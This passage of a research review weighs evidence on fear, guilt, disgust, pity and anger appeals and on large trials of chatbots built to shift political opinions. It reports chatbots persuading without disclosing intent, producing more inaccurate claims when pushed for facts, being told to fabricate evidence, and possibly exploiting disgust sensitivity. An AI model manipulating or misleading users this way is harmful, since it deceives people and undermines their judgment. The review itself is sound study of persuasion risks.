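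The nearest thing to a test with real messages comes from the pandemic. *It's Time to be disgusting about COVID-19*, by Mermin-Bunnell and Ahn, compared how liberals and conservatives responded to disgusting public health messages. The messages worked better on conservatives than on liberals, according to Hyperallergic's *Conservatives Respond More to "Disgusting" Health Warnings, Yale Study Says*. In a second phase in April 2021, with 1,500 people, disgusting images moved conservatives more than offers of money or doughnuts did.

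This result is encouraging for a persuader, but it does not show that disgust-prone people are easier to persuade. Politics is a crude proxy for disgust sensitivity, as the small gap between Republicans and Democrats suggests. Liberals may already have been following health advice, which would leave less room for any message to change them. Comparing disgusting pictures with offers of money is also a poor way to isolate the effect of disgust, because the two differ in almost every respect. And the study did not establish whether anyone did what they said they would.

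Two other experiments measured disgust sensitivity itself, but used faces instead of messages. In *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity*, Ong, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2014) showed people disgusted facial expressions, in some cases too briefly to notice, and asked about dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. On average, the unnoticed faces made people more willing to accept the harm, though one might expect disgust to make them condemn it. People's disgust sensitivity affected both how far their judgments moved and in which direction. *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* reports the same pattern in a task where people could gain money by being dishonest.

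If that pattern holds for persuasive text, targeting would be risky, since the same passage could push some readers towards the persuader's view and others away from it. But it may not hold, because the experiments showed people a disgusted face before an unrelated dilemma rather than giving them an argument. Several promising differences between people have also disappeared on retesting in such research on unrelated disgust.

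To exploit disgust sensitivity, a chatbot would also have to guess it from a conversation, and large trials covered later in the report found that personalizing arguments added little. To test directly whether disgust sensitivity matters, researchers could measure it some weeks beforehand, so that the message could not affect the answers, and then randomly assign people to a vivid or a dry text with the same facts.

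Such a test would have to be large. If the vivid text shifts opinion by 0.2 standard deviations on average, about 800 people are enough to detect the shift. Suppose the shift is 0.3 in the more disgust-sensitive half and 0.1 in the other half. Detecting that difference with the same reliability takes more than 3,000 people, because each shift is estimated from only half the sample and the errors in the two estimates add up.

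## Fear, anger, guilt, pity and vivid detail

Frightening messages have the best evidence of any emotional appeal. On average they shift attitudes, intentions and behaviour by about 0.29 standard deviations, more than twice Landy and Goodwin's estimate for unrelated disgust. Guilt appeals have a smaller effect. Anger seems to push people to act without changing what they think. The best-known way to evoke pity, telling the story of one named victim, failed when researchers tested it again with large samples.

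### Fear

A fear appeal describes a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. For instance, a leaflet might tell women that one in fourteen will develop breast cancer and ask them to examine themselves regularly. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants, mostly from experiments on health. More frightening messages moved people towards the recommendation (d = 0.29, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). On the 100-point scale used earlier for the meat-inspection plan, that would be about 7 points.

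Most of these studies were small, with an average sample of 110 people. An experiment of that size has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a d of 0.29. But Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find the usual signs of publication bias. Their funnel plot was symmetrical, unlike the one for disgust, and effects were not smaller in larger studies.

They conclude that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. That conclusion concerns averages for broad kinds of message, and individual results varied widely (I² was 85%). By the rough calculation used earlier for disgust, the standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.5. If those effects follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of the more frightening messages did worse than the milder alternative.

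It is also unclear whether fear itself persuades people. In the 71 samples that measured fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation, but the other 177 did not measure it. A more frightening message usually also claims that the danger is greater, which gives even a calm reader a reason to act. Messages that stressed both how serious the danger was and how likely it was to affect the reader had an average effect of 0.39, compared with 0.12 for messages that stressed neither.

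One of the pooled studies, published by Smart and Fejer in 1974, suggests that the effect of a frightening message depends on what the audience already knows. Frightening messages about marijuana had almost no effect on 856 people who did not use it (−0.05) and, if anything, the opposite of the intended effect on 249 who did (−0.17). Messages about a fictional drug had an effect of 1.66 on 194 people, who could only know what the experimenters told them about it and so had no earlier beliefs to weigh against the message.

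Beyond a certain point, more fear does not seem to make a message more persuasive. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in 21 samples. The average difference was −0.05, although the confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24. A chatbot that kept adding gruesome details to a warning would probably gain little.

The effects do not seem to fade quickly. For messages that did not mention death, the average effect was 0.34 when researchers measured it on the same day and 0.46 when they waited more than two weeks. For messages that mentioned death, the averages were 0.16 and 0.35. Only 27 samples had the longer delay, and the early and late figures come from different studies, so they don't show that the effect grows.

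#### Why an effective action helps

Fear appeals work about twice as well when they assure people they can do something about the danger (an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 without the assurance). The assurance can be about the person ("you can do this in five minutes") or about the action ("this vaccine prevents the disease"). Researchers call the first self-efficacy and the second response efficacy.

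Several theories explain this similarly. A frightened person considers whether the recommended action would remove the danger. If it would, taking the action also relieves the fear. If it wouldn't, the person can still reduce the fear by dismissing the message. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes 1953 research in which Janis and Feshbach identified several such defences. People stopped paying attention, turned against whoever was warning them, or played down the threat.

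Wong and Cappella tested the idea on smokers in 2009. Threatening messages had no effect on intentions to quit when they offered little assurance (−0.01, 277 people) and a large effect when they offered a lot (0.81, 278 people). The pooled figures are weaker evidence, because many of the messages with and without an assurance come from different experiments. The assurance also gives people a reason to act whether or not they are frightened.

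Some researchers argue that fear appeals without such an assurance do harm. Peters, Ruiter and Kok reported negative effects in a 2013 meta-analysis. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Kok and other colleagues later argued that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, which revived the dispute and drew numerous replies. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.21 for messages without an assurance, which is evidence against the claim that such messages generally backfire.

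Fear also works better for single acts, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than for habits, such as exercise (0.21). If that carries over to politics, a frightening message would be better at getting someone to sign a petition than at turning them into a regular campaigner.

### Graphic warnings on tobacco

Graphic tobacco warnings show images such as diseased lungs, so they can evoke integral disgust as well as fear. *Appeal to fear in health care* notes that campaigns that use them have had varying success.

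The warnings seem to affect attitudes and intentions. Stark and colleagues added a graphic label to advertisements for tobacco products marketed as less harmful. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, the labels' effects on attitudes and intentions were 0.24 for lozenges, 0.42 for cigarettes and 0.34 for oral tobacco, with 90 people in each sample. These effects are close to the average of 0.26 for all 40 samples on smoking, many of which used other kinds of message.

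People who intend to quit often keep smoking, so studies that measure smoking matter more than those that measure intentions. Smith and Stutts showed adolescents anti-smoking advertisements that warned of harm to their looks or their health, then followed them for more than two weeks. The effects on behaviour were 0.29 for boys and 0.38 for girls, though each figure comes from fewer than 80 people.

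A much larger 2016 trial by Brewer, Hall, Noar and colleagues followed 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. Their packs had either a picture of the harms of smoking on the front and back or an ordinary text warning on the side. Of those with the pictures, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of the others. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking, so the pictures got about one extra smoker in 50 to stop for a week. These differences convert to a d of about 0.14 for quit attempts and 0.23 for a week's abstinence.

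The picture warnings were also bigger and harder to miss than the text warnings, and they were worded differently, so the result may not be due to fear or disgust.

### Guilt

A guilt appeal makes people feel that they have fallen short of their own standards, usually by drawing attention to someone who is suffering. People who feel guilty want to make amends, for example by apologizing or giving money, and the persuader offers them a way to do so.

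Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *When guilt works*, pooled 26 studies with 7,512 participants and found that guilt appeals had an average effect (g) of 0.19. That figure includes ratings of how guilty people felt, which are a manipulation check rather than a measure of persuasion. The simple average of the remaining results is about 0.15. The effect was 0.14 on attitudes, 0.29 on intentions and 0.16 on behaviour.

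Even these figures may be too high. Peng and colleagues' statistical tests showed no publication bias, but the four unpublished studies averaged 0.01, compared with 0.22 for the 22 published ones. The effect also shows little sign of lasting. It averaged 0.21 immediately after the message and 0.13 within a week, and was −0.03 in the one study with a longer delay.

Appeals seem to be less persuasive when they blame the audience. Those that only described someone's suffering had an average effect of 0.36, while those that held the audience responsible averaged 0.08. Peng and colleagues suggest that people may reject the blame by justifying what they did or denying that it was wrong. Suggesting a way to make amends seems to help, much as suggesting an effective action helps fear appeals. Appeals that suggested a way to make amends averaged 0.22 and those that did not averaged −0.20, but only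 three studies tested appeals without one.

*Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (Turner and Rains, 2021) found that stronger appeals increased guilt (a correlation of 0.29) and that guilt appeals also caused anger (0.24). The amount of guilt an appeal produced did not predict how much it persuaded people, which is some evidence against the view that guilt is what persuades them. Perhaps the added anger cancels out the effect of the added guilt, or perhaps the description of the suffering persuades people without making them feel guilty.

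#### Guilt in conversations about donations

Talking to a chatbot is more like having a conversation than reading a leaflet. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, analysed 1,017 online dialogues in which one person tried to persuade another to give part of their pay to Save the Children. Three language models labelled each of the persuaders' 10,600 messages as one of 41 persuasion strategies or as ordinary conversation. In a typical guilt appeal, a persuader says that children are dying of hunger every minute and asks, "Don't you want to help stop that?"

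Guilt appeals were the only strategy significantly linked to fewer donations. People donated in 32.7% of the 104 dialogues that contained one, compared with 56.0% of the other 913 (equivalent to a d of about −0.53). The gap was about 23 percentage points whichever of the three models labelled the dialogues, although only 16 dialogues were labelled as containing guilt by all three.

But persuaders may have turned to guilt because the other person was already refusing. The timing fits this explanation. The donation rate was 46% when the first guilt appeal came early in the conversation, 34% when it came in the middle and 16% when it came late. Only the 16% rate differed reliably from the rate in dialogues without guilt appeals.

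When Petrova and colleagues also adjusted for how positive and interested the other person sounded, the link weakened but did not disappear (odds ratio 0.60, d about −0.28). This adjustment is imperfect because a guilt appeal can itself make the other person more negative. Replies that came straight after a guilt appeal were negative 27% of the time, compared with about a tenth of replies overall. To find out whether guilt reduces donations, researchers would have to tell randomly chosen persuaders to use it.

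The broad categories of strategy used in a dialogue accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in whether people donated, by a rough statistical measure.

### Pity for a single victim

Charities often show donors one named child instead of a statistic about millions. Psychologists call the supposed advantage the identifiable victim effect. The usual explanation is that a specific person is easier to picture, which makes people feel more sympathy and give more. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic published one of the best-known demonstrations in 2007.

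The average effect was small even before correction for publication bias. In 2016, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 (a d of about 0.10). The three studies with the most statistical power, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004, found almost no effect. When Maier and colleagues corrected for publication bias, the average correlation fell to 0.002.

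Replication Index, a blog about research methods, argues that the correction method pulls estimates towards zero even when an effect is real. If so, the corrected average does not prove that the effect is absent.

Maier and colleagues tried to repeat the 2007 study and found no identifiable victim effect. Their confidence interval rules out an effect larger than about d = 0.11, and their result does not depend on that correction. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists theirs as the only replication of the study and classes it as a failure. However, the donations were hypothetical, and people may be more easily moved when they have real money to give.

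Another classic result has failed to replicate. Kogut and Ritov reported in 2005 that identifying victims with details such as a name and photograph made Israeli students more willing to help one sick child, but not a group of eight. Other researchers repeated the study with 1,835 Americans, who said how much of an imaginary $5 payment they would give. Names and photographs made no difference to the amount offered, either for one child or for eight. In one condition more than a third of participants offered the full $5, so the $5 limit may have hidden a small effect.

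The names and photographs did not make participants feel more sympathy or distress either, so the experiment is a poor test of whether pity increases giving. Participants who felt more sympathy offered more money, but this may be because generous people are more sympathetic. Participants offered less to children whose Russian names marked them as foreign than to unidentified children (d = −0.19).

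### Anger

Messages that provoke anger usually tell people that someone is treating them or others unfairly, for instance that a tobacco company is deceiving its customers. Anger makes people want to confront whoever is responsible, whereas disgust makes them want to withdraw, so anger should be good at getting people to act.

The evidence fits this, though not strongly. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018) pooled 55 studies with 6,805 participants. Anger had a correlation of 0.15 with behaviour, which converts to a d of about 0.30, but no significant correlation with attitudes (−0.03) or intentions (0.06). Anger may mobilize people who already agree. But the result for behaviour only just reached statistical significance (p = .04), and it is odd that anger would change what people do without changing what they intend to do.

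Walter and colleagues found that anger helped persuasion when it came from the message rather than from something unrelated, when the arguments were strong, and when the message told people they could do something about the problem. The quality of the arguments mattered only at lower levels of anger, which suggests that very angry people stop distinguishing good arguments from bad ones.

Walter and colleagues describe an earlier American national survey in which angrier people took part in politics more, including in demanding ways such as attending a rally. Fear did not predict these demanding kinds of participation. Since this was a survey, the anger may instead have come from being involved in politics.

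Readers tend to find arguments less convincing when those arguments make them angry. Greschner and Klinger (2024), in *Fearful Falcons and Angry Llamas*, had people in Germany read 300 short arguments for statements such as "Camels store fat in their hump". Three people rated how convincing each argument was and named the main emotion it provoked, if any. Arguments that provoked pride scored highest, followed by joy and interest. Those that provoked anger scored lowest, below arguments that provoked no emotion.

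This doesn't show that a persuader should make readers proud. Readers chose pride only four times, and they seldom agreed on which emotion an argument provoked. The bad argument could also have caused the anger. Someone who reads a false claim about vaccines may be annoyed because it is unconvincing.

### Emotion in political advertising

Campaign advertisements often try to make voters angry or afraid, and researchers have tested them on far more people than most other emotional appeals. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 Americans, mostly on advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones.

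Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed an archive of 146 experiments in which campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Because they had the complete archive, publication bias could not distort the results. Some advertisements were more persuasive than others, but common theories of persuasion were of limited use in predicting which ones, and a theory that worked in one context often failed in another. A campaign therefore has little reason to assume that an emotional advertisement will work better than an informative one, and would do better to test both.

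### Vivid detail

Pictures and stories make a danger or a victim easier to imagine, but the pooled studies give little evidence that they persuade better than plain text. Fear appeals that used text had an average effect of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for pictures and videos. Guilt appeals averaged 0.32 with text alone and 0.18 with text and images. These figures come from different studies on different subjects, and Tannenbaum and colleagues do not treat their difference as reliable, but neither comparison suggests an advantage for images.

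Peng and colleagues found that guilt appeals told as stories had a larger average effect than other guilt appeals (0.32 against 0.15). But this advantage disappeared when they controlled for other differences between the studies, such as the topic and how researchers induced guilt.

Pictures can also backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which images of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

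Pictures evoke more disgust than written scripts do, but a stronger feeling does not guarantee more persuasion. Vivid details can also distract people from other facts, as the photographs of dengue symptoms did. On this evidence, a text-only chatbot is at no clear disadvantage.

### Attention and sharing

A message can hold people's attention or spread widely without changing anyone's mind. Walter and colleagues describe an experiment in which people spent longer on a news page when the story made them angry than when it frightened them or left them calm. In another study, people whom an anti-smoking campaign made angrier were more likely to discuss it. Neither result shows that the message persuaded anyone. Closer attention can work against a persuader, because moderately angry readers are quicker to notice a weak argument.

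There is evidence that fear appeals improve attitudes toward vaccination, but little evidence on whether they lead more people to get vaccinated. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved information seeking, word of mouth, attitudes and intentions. They affected attitudes and information processing more than intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. In it, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and vaccination uptake was the same either way.

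### Why people use emotion anyway

Emotional appeals are common partly because people use them out of habit, so their popularity is weak evidence that they work. Using laboratory experiments and real-world data, Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren (2018), in *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language*, found that people choose more emotional words when they want to persuade someone. In a preregistered experiment, people did this even when an emotional appeal might backfire. Rocklage and colleagues also found direct evidence that people associate emotion with persuasion in memory, which would explain why they don't adjust to the audience.

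### How the appeals compare

The table gives effects as d or g, converted from correlations or percentages where necessary.

| Emotion | Effect size | Outcome | Replication status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.29 overall; 0.43 with an assurance that people can act, 0.21 without | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined | Many small studies with a consistent positive average; researchers dispute the effect without an assurance |
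| Fear and disgust (graphic tobacco warnings) | 0.14 and 0.23 | Attempts to quit, and a week without smoking | Both figures from one trial of 2,149 smokers |
| Guilt | 0.14, 0.29 and 0.16 | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | Near zero in four unpublished studies; linked to fewer donations by Petrova and colleagues |
| Pity (one identified victim) | 0.10, or about zero after correction for publication bias | Donations and willingness to help | Failed in two replications, both with hypothetical donations |
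| Anger | −0.06, 0.12 and 0.30 | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | Significant only for behaviour (p = .04) |
| Pride and joy | No estimate | Ratings of how convincing an argument is | One correlational study, by Greschner and Klinger |

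## Facts and feelings in large trials of persuasive chatbots

A nine-minute conversation with a chatbot can move people's political opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly two-fifths of the change may remain a month later. In the largest trial, chatbots were most persuasive when researchers told them to give facts. But the researchers never told a chatbot to frighten, anger or disgust anyone, so the trial does not show that facts persuade better than feelings. A later trial with newer models found no overall benefit from telling chatbots to give facts.

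### The largest trial

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which chatbots tried to change the political opinions of UK adults. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, although some people took part in more than one. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, talked to a chatbot by text, and then rated the policy again. The chatbot argued for a fixed position without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. People in the control group had no persuasive conversation, and most chatted about something unrelated, such as dogs or office work.

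The researchers used 19 language models and 707 policy positions, from nuclear power to tuition fees. Conversations persuaded people more than written messages did. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more.

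Each chatbot also received one of eight prompts at random. Seven described a strategy from research on persuasion, and the eighth, the basic prompt, told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The table compares each strategy with the basic prompt across all the experiments. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Effect compared with the basic prompt (pp) | Claims per conversation |
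|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Switch freely between the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that similar people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell a sympathetic story about a person | −0.02 | 6.9 |
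| Moral reframing | Connect the policy to the user's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points, and the basic prompt moved it by 8.34. If the standard deviation is about 25, as in the earlier example about meat inspection, these are effect sizes (d) of about 0.42 and 0.33. The advantage of asking for facts is then about 0.09, slightly less than Landy and Goodwin's estimate for unrelated disgust. The trial could detect such a small difference because thousands of people talked to a chatbot with each prompt.

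### Counting the facts

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the best strategies worked by supplying more information. To test this, they measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. GPT-4o listed these claims in each message, leaving out obvious ones, and found 466,769 in about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.87).

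Strategies that produced more claims generally persuaded people more. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight strategies to compare, the true correlation could be close to zero or almost perfect (0.09 to 0.99). Persuasion correlated more strongly with whether participants said they had learned a lot, and this estimate was more precise (0.90, 0.55 to 1.00). However, people may also say they learned a lot because the conversation changed their mind.

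The number of claims does not explain all of the results. In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced almost eight more claims per conversation than the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been about 2.3 points more persuasive, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. The content of the claims probably matters too. A statistic on how many neighbours support a policy is a checkable claim, but it gives people little reason to think the policy will work.

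Additional facts also seem to have diminishing returns. In one set of conversations with GPT-4o, the information prompt added about six claims and 2.7 points of persuasion. In the third experiment, which used newer models, it added about 17 claims and only 2.8 points.

Something other than the number of claims must also have made some models more persuasive. In the second experiment, the researchers trained a separate model to predict which reply would persuade a user most, then had the chatbot send the one it ranked highest out of at least 12 candidates. With the open models they tested, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 points. The selected replies might have contained better facts, a friendlier tone or more emotional language, but we can't tell which from the number of claims.

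### Whether facts beat feelings

Strong emotion hardly features in the eight prompts. The researchers did not ask for fear, anger, guilt or disgust in any prompt. The storytelling prompt comes closest, with a request for "specific, emotional details that make the story memorable". For deep canvassing, the researchers told models to validate the user's emotions, and for debate they included "crisis" in a long list of rhetorical devices. In the information prompt, they told models to build a logical case "rather than using emotional appeals".

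The storytelling prompt did no better than the basic one, but this is weak evidence against emotional appeals. The researchers told each model to present its stories as being about people the model had recently spoken to online. Participants knew from the consent form that they might be talking to an AI, so some may not have believed that these people existed.

Nobody measured whether the stories moved people, either. Participants later rated how much they had enjoyed the conversation, how much they had learned, how strong the arguments were and whether they felt understood, but not whether they felt afraid, angry or disgusted. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations and found that models mostly used the strategy they had been given, so the chatbots did tell stories. But without a measure of emotion, we can't tell whether emotion failed to persuade people or the chatbots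 failed to evoke it.

The information prompt could also produce emotional conversations. A model arguing against cuts to meat inspections could report that inspectors had found faeces on one carcass in ten. If true, this is a relevant fact, and it would count as one claim, just as a figure for the inspectors' salaries would. But it would disgust some readers, and the disgust might help persuade them. The trial therefore compared prompts that asked for different amounts of information, which is not the same as comparing facts with feelings.

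Many of the policies, such as those on corporation tax, rail infrastructure and the voting system, would also be hard to make disgusting. An emotional strategy would have a better chance in a trial about slaughterhouses, sewage or infectious disease.

An emotional prompt would need only a small advantage, roughly 0.09, to match the information prompt. The average effect of fear appeals in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis was about three times that (0.29), though part of it may come from information about the danger.

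Hackenburg and colleagues write that their evidence shows only that the psychological strategies were less effective as these models carried them out, and suggest that people may find AI less empathetic than a human. Human canvassers have had success with deep canvassing, which depends on the other person feeling heard. A chatbot that does it badly wastes several turns asking questions before it makes an argument.

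### Newer models and the same prompt

The advantage of the information prompt did not replicate overall when other researchers tested it on newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, run in August and November 2025. They tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. Half the chatbots received a plain instruction to persuade. The others received an information prompt, which in the first experiment was identical to the one in the UK trial.

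The table gives the increase in the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side, compared with a placebo group. These figures are not comparable with the UK results, which measure movement along a scale.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
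| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less so. The evidence for the decline is fairly good, because it appeared in both GPT models and the drop for GPT-4.1 is larger than chance would easily explain. The gains for Claude and Grok are well within the margin of error.

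The choice of issues may explain part of the conflict with the UK trial. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about immigration and the minimum wage, so new facts may sway them less than facts about an obscure question of planning law would. But this would not explain why the prompt made the GPT models less persuasive.

Chen and colleagues also examined what the chatbots did in 4,790 conversations. GPT-5 mini read samples and proposed ten strategies that might explain why some conversations were more persuasive. GPT-5.2 then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each strategy featured in each conversation. A human assistant also rated 100 of the conversations, and these ratings correlated positively with GPT-5.2's for all ten strategies.

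- Calls to action, such as asking the user to phone their representative, had the strongest link with persuasion. Each extra point on the rating went with a shift of 0.38 on the five-point opinion scale.
- Explicit sources and numbers had almost no link (0.007), although the information prompt made models use more of them.
- Rebutting or challenging the user went with less persuasion (−0.33), as did admitting uncertainty or trade-offs (−0.12).

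None of these links shows cause and effect. A chatbot is more likely to suggest phoning a representative when the user is already starting to agree, and to argue when the user is resisting. The link between guilt appeals and fewer donations had the same problem, as does the near-zero result for sources and numbers, which therefore doesn't prove that evidence is useless.

Again, none of the ten strategies is an appeal to fear, anger or disgust. The closest is appealing to morals and values, which was more common with the plain prompt than with the information prompt. So the GPT models persuaded people better when they used more moral language and fewer statistics. But GPT-5 also made far more calls to action with the plain prompt, so its greater persuasiveness with that prompt may have had nothing to do with morals.

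Another way to test the importance of facts is to bar chatbots from using facts and evidence. According to Chen and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with some chatbots in a study of 12 models in three elections, and concluded that facts made chatbots more persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that a model forbidden to use facts may just argue badly. A chatbot that has to evade the question "how much would it cost?" will look incompetent or dishonest, however much facts matter in general. A trial that barred emotional language would have the same problem, because a chatbot with no warmth might also put people off.

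### Chatbots compared with human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. It combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and the average difference was 0.02 in favour of the models (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Results varied considerably between studies (I² was 76%), but there were too few studies to explain why. The estimated advantage of conversations over single messages is unreliable, because it rose from 0.05 in a simple comparison to 0.49 after the researchers adjusted for the model and the subject.

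The meta-analysis bears on emotion because, as Hölbling and colleagues observe, the human messages were typically more vivid and personally engaging, while the models relied more on analysis and coherent information. If vivid emotion were a large advantage, one would expect the human messages to have been more persuasive. But the messages differed in many other ways, and the studies hardly ever measured the psychological processes behind persuasion. The models may have compensated for weaker emotional appeal with stronger arguments, in which case a model that could do both would be more persuasive than either the humans or these models.

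The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model in the analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the later American trial, chatbots persuaded more people than real campaign advertisements did. On immigration, they persuaded 20.3% of people on average, compared with 13.5% for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, they persuaded 13.6%, compared with 5.9% for the video. Chen and colleagues took the 5.9% figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it, because a technical fault had left their own video blank. People also spent longer with the chatbots, which wrote over 600 words in a typical conversation. The comparison can help a campaign decide how to spend its money, but it doesn't show that a chatbot argues better than a person would in the same number of words.

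### More persuasion, less accuracy

In the UK trial, the information prompt made chatbots most persuasive but also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and its ratings correlated strongly with those of the professional fact-checkers (0.84). Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, that share was 78% with other prompts and 62% with the information prompt. For xAI's Grok 3, it fell from 73% to 45%.

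A likely explanation is that a model asked for two or three times as many facts soon runs out of good ones and starts to produce doubtful figures. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would help, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt (the difference was −0.7 points, within chance). However, this was a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole trial, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

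The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such a chatbot would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed with it. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

This complicates a simple preference for factual over emotional persuasion. A user who resists a revolting description of a meat plant may be less wary of a list of statistics, yet on these figures almost a third of the list could be wrong. False claims can also evoke disgust. If a chatbot invents an outbreak of food poisoning, the reader's disgust may be reasonable, and the problem is that the claim is false.

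### Personalization

Giving a model information about the user made it only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. One added the user's initial rating and written explanation to the prompt. The other two used such details, along with facts like age, education and party, to train the chatbot or to choose among its replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of about 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

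The researchers take this as evidence that people respond to political messages in broadly similar ways, which would leave a persuader little to gain from tailoring messages to each person. But they did not measure disgust sensitivity or any other emotional trait, so the trial does not rule out that a model would persuade better with information about who is easily disgusted. The trial does give a reason to expect any such gain to be small, because the models already had a good deal of information about each user, including the user's trust in AI and how much they cared about the issue.

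Writing in the style of the reader's own party did not help much either. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote messages to 4,955 Americans in the style of a Democrat or a Republican. Compared with ordinary GPT-4 messages, those in the style of the reader's own party were about 1.2 points more persuasive when they argued for a position and about 1.3 points less persuasive when they argued against one. Both differences could have been due to chance. The ordinary messages were 2 to 3 points more persuasive than those written by professional political consultants.

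But readers correctly identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time, so many of them cannot have felt they were hearing from their own side. As with storytelling, the experiment is better evidence of how well the model carried out the strategy than of how well the strategy works.

### What remains after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. The persuasive effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 in one set of conversations (36% remained) and from 9.0 to 3.8 in another (42%). This is a lasting effect by the standards of political persuasion, and it came from a single conversation.

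Much of the advantage of conversation over a written message seems to have worn off within a month. People who had talked to GPT-4o initially moved almost 3 points further than those who had read its 200-word message. A month later, the effect was 3.2 points for conversation and 3.0 for the written message, though the estimate for the message is imprecise (1.5 to 4.5). Perhaps people briefly agree with a chatbot that has just answered their objections, then forget the answers.

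The researchers did not report the follow-up results for each prompt, so it is unknown whether facts change opinions for longer than stories do. They acknowledge that it is also unclear how many people would finish such a conversation without being paid. Neither of the two large trials measured behaviour such as voting.

Chatbots can also change beliefs that people hold strongly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) built DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues with people about a conspiracy theory they believe in. Participants believed the theory less after the conversation, and the researchers describe the reduction as durable. This suggests that facts can weaken such beliefs, although the patient and courteous conversation may also have helped.

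Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that studies like these define persuasion too narrowly. Most measure an opinion just before and just after one conversation, whereas persuasion in ordinary life happens over time and includes changes in what people do and where they look for information. Wardle and colleagues accept that randomized trials are essential for establishing cause and effect, but object that trials treat a chatbot as a fixed stimulus, like a leaflet, when each conversation develops differently and users have very different ideas of what they are talking to.

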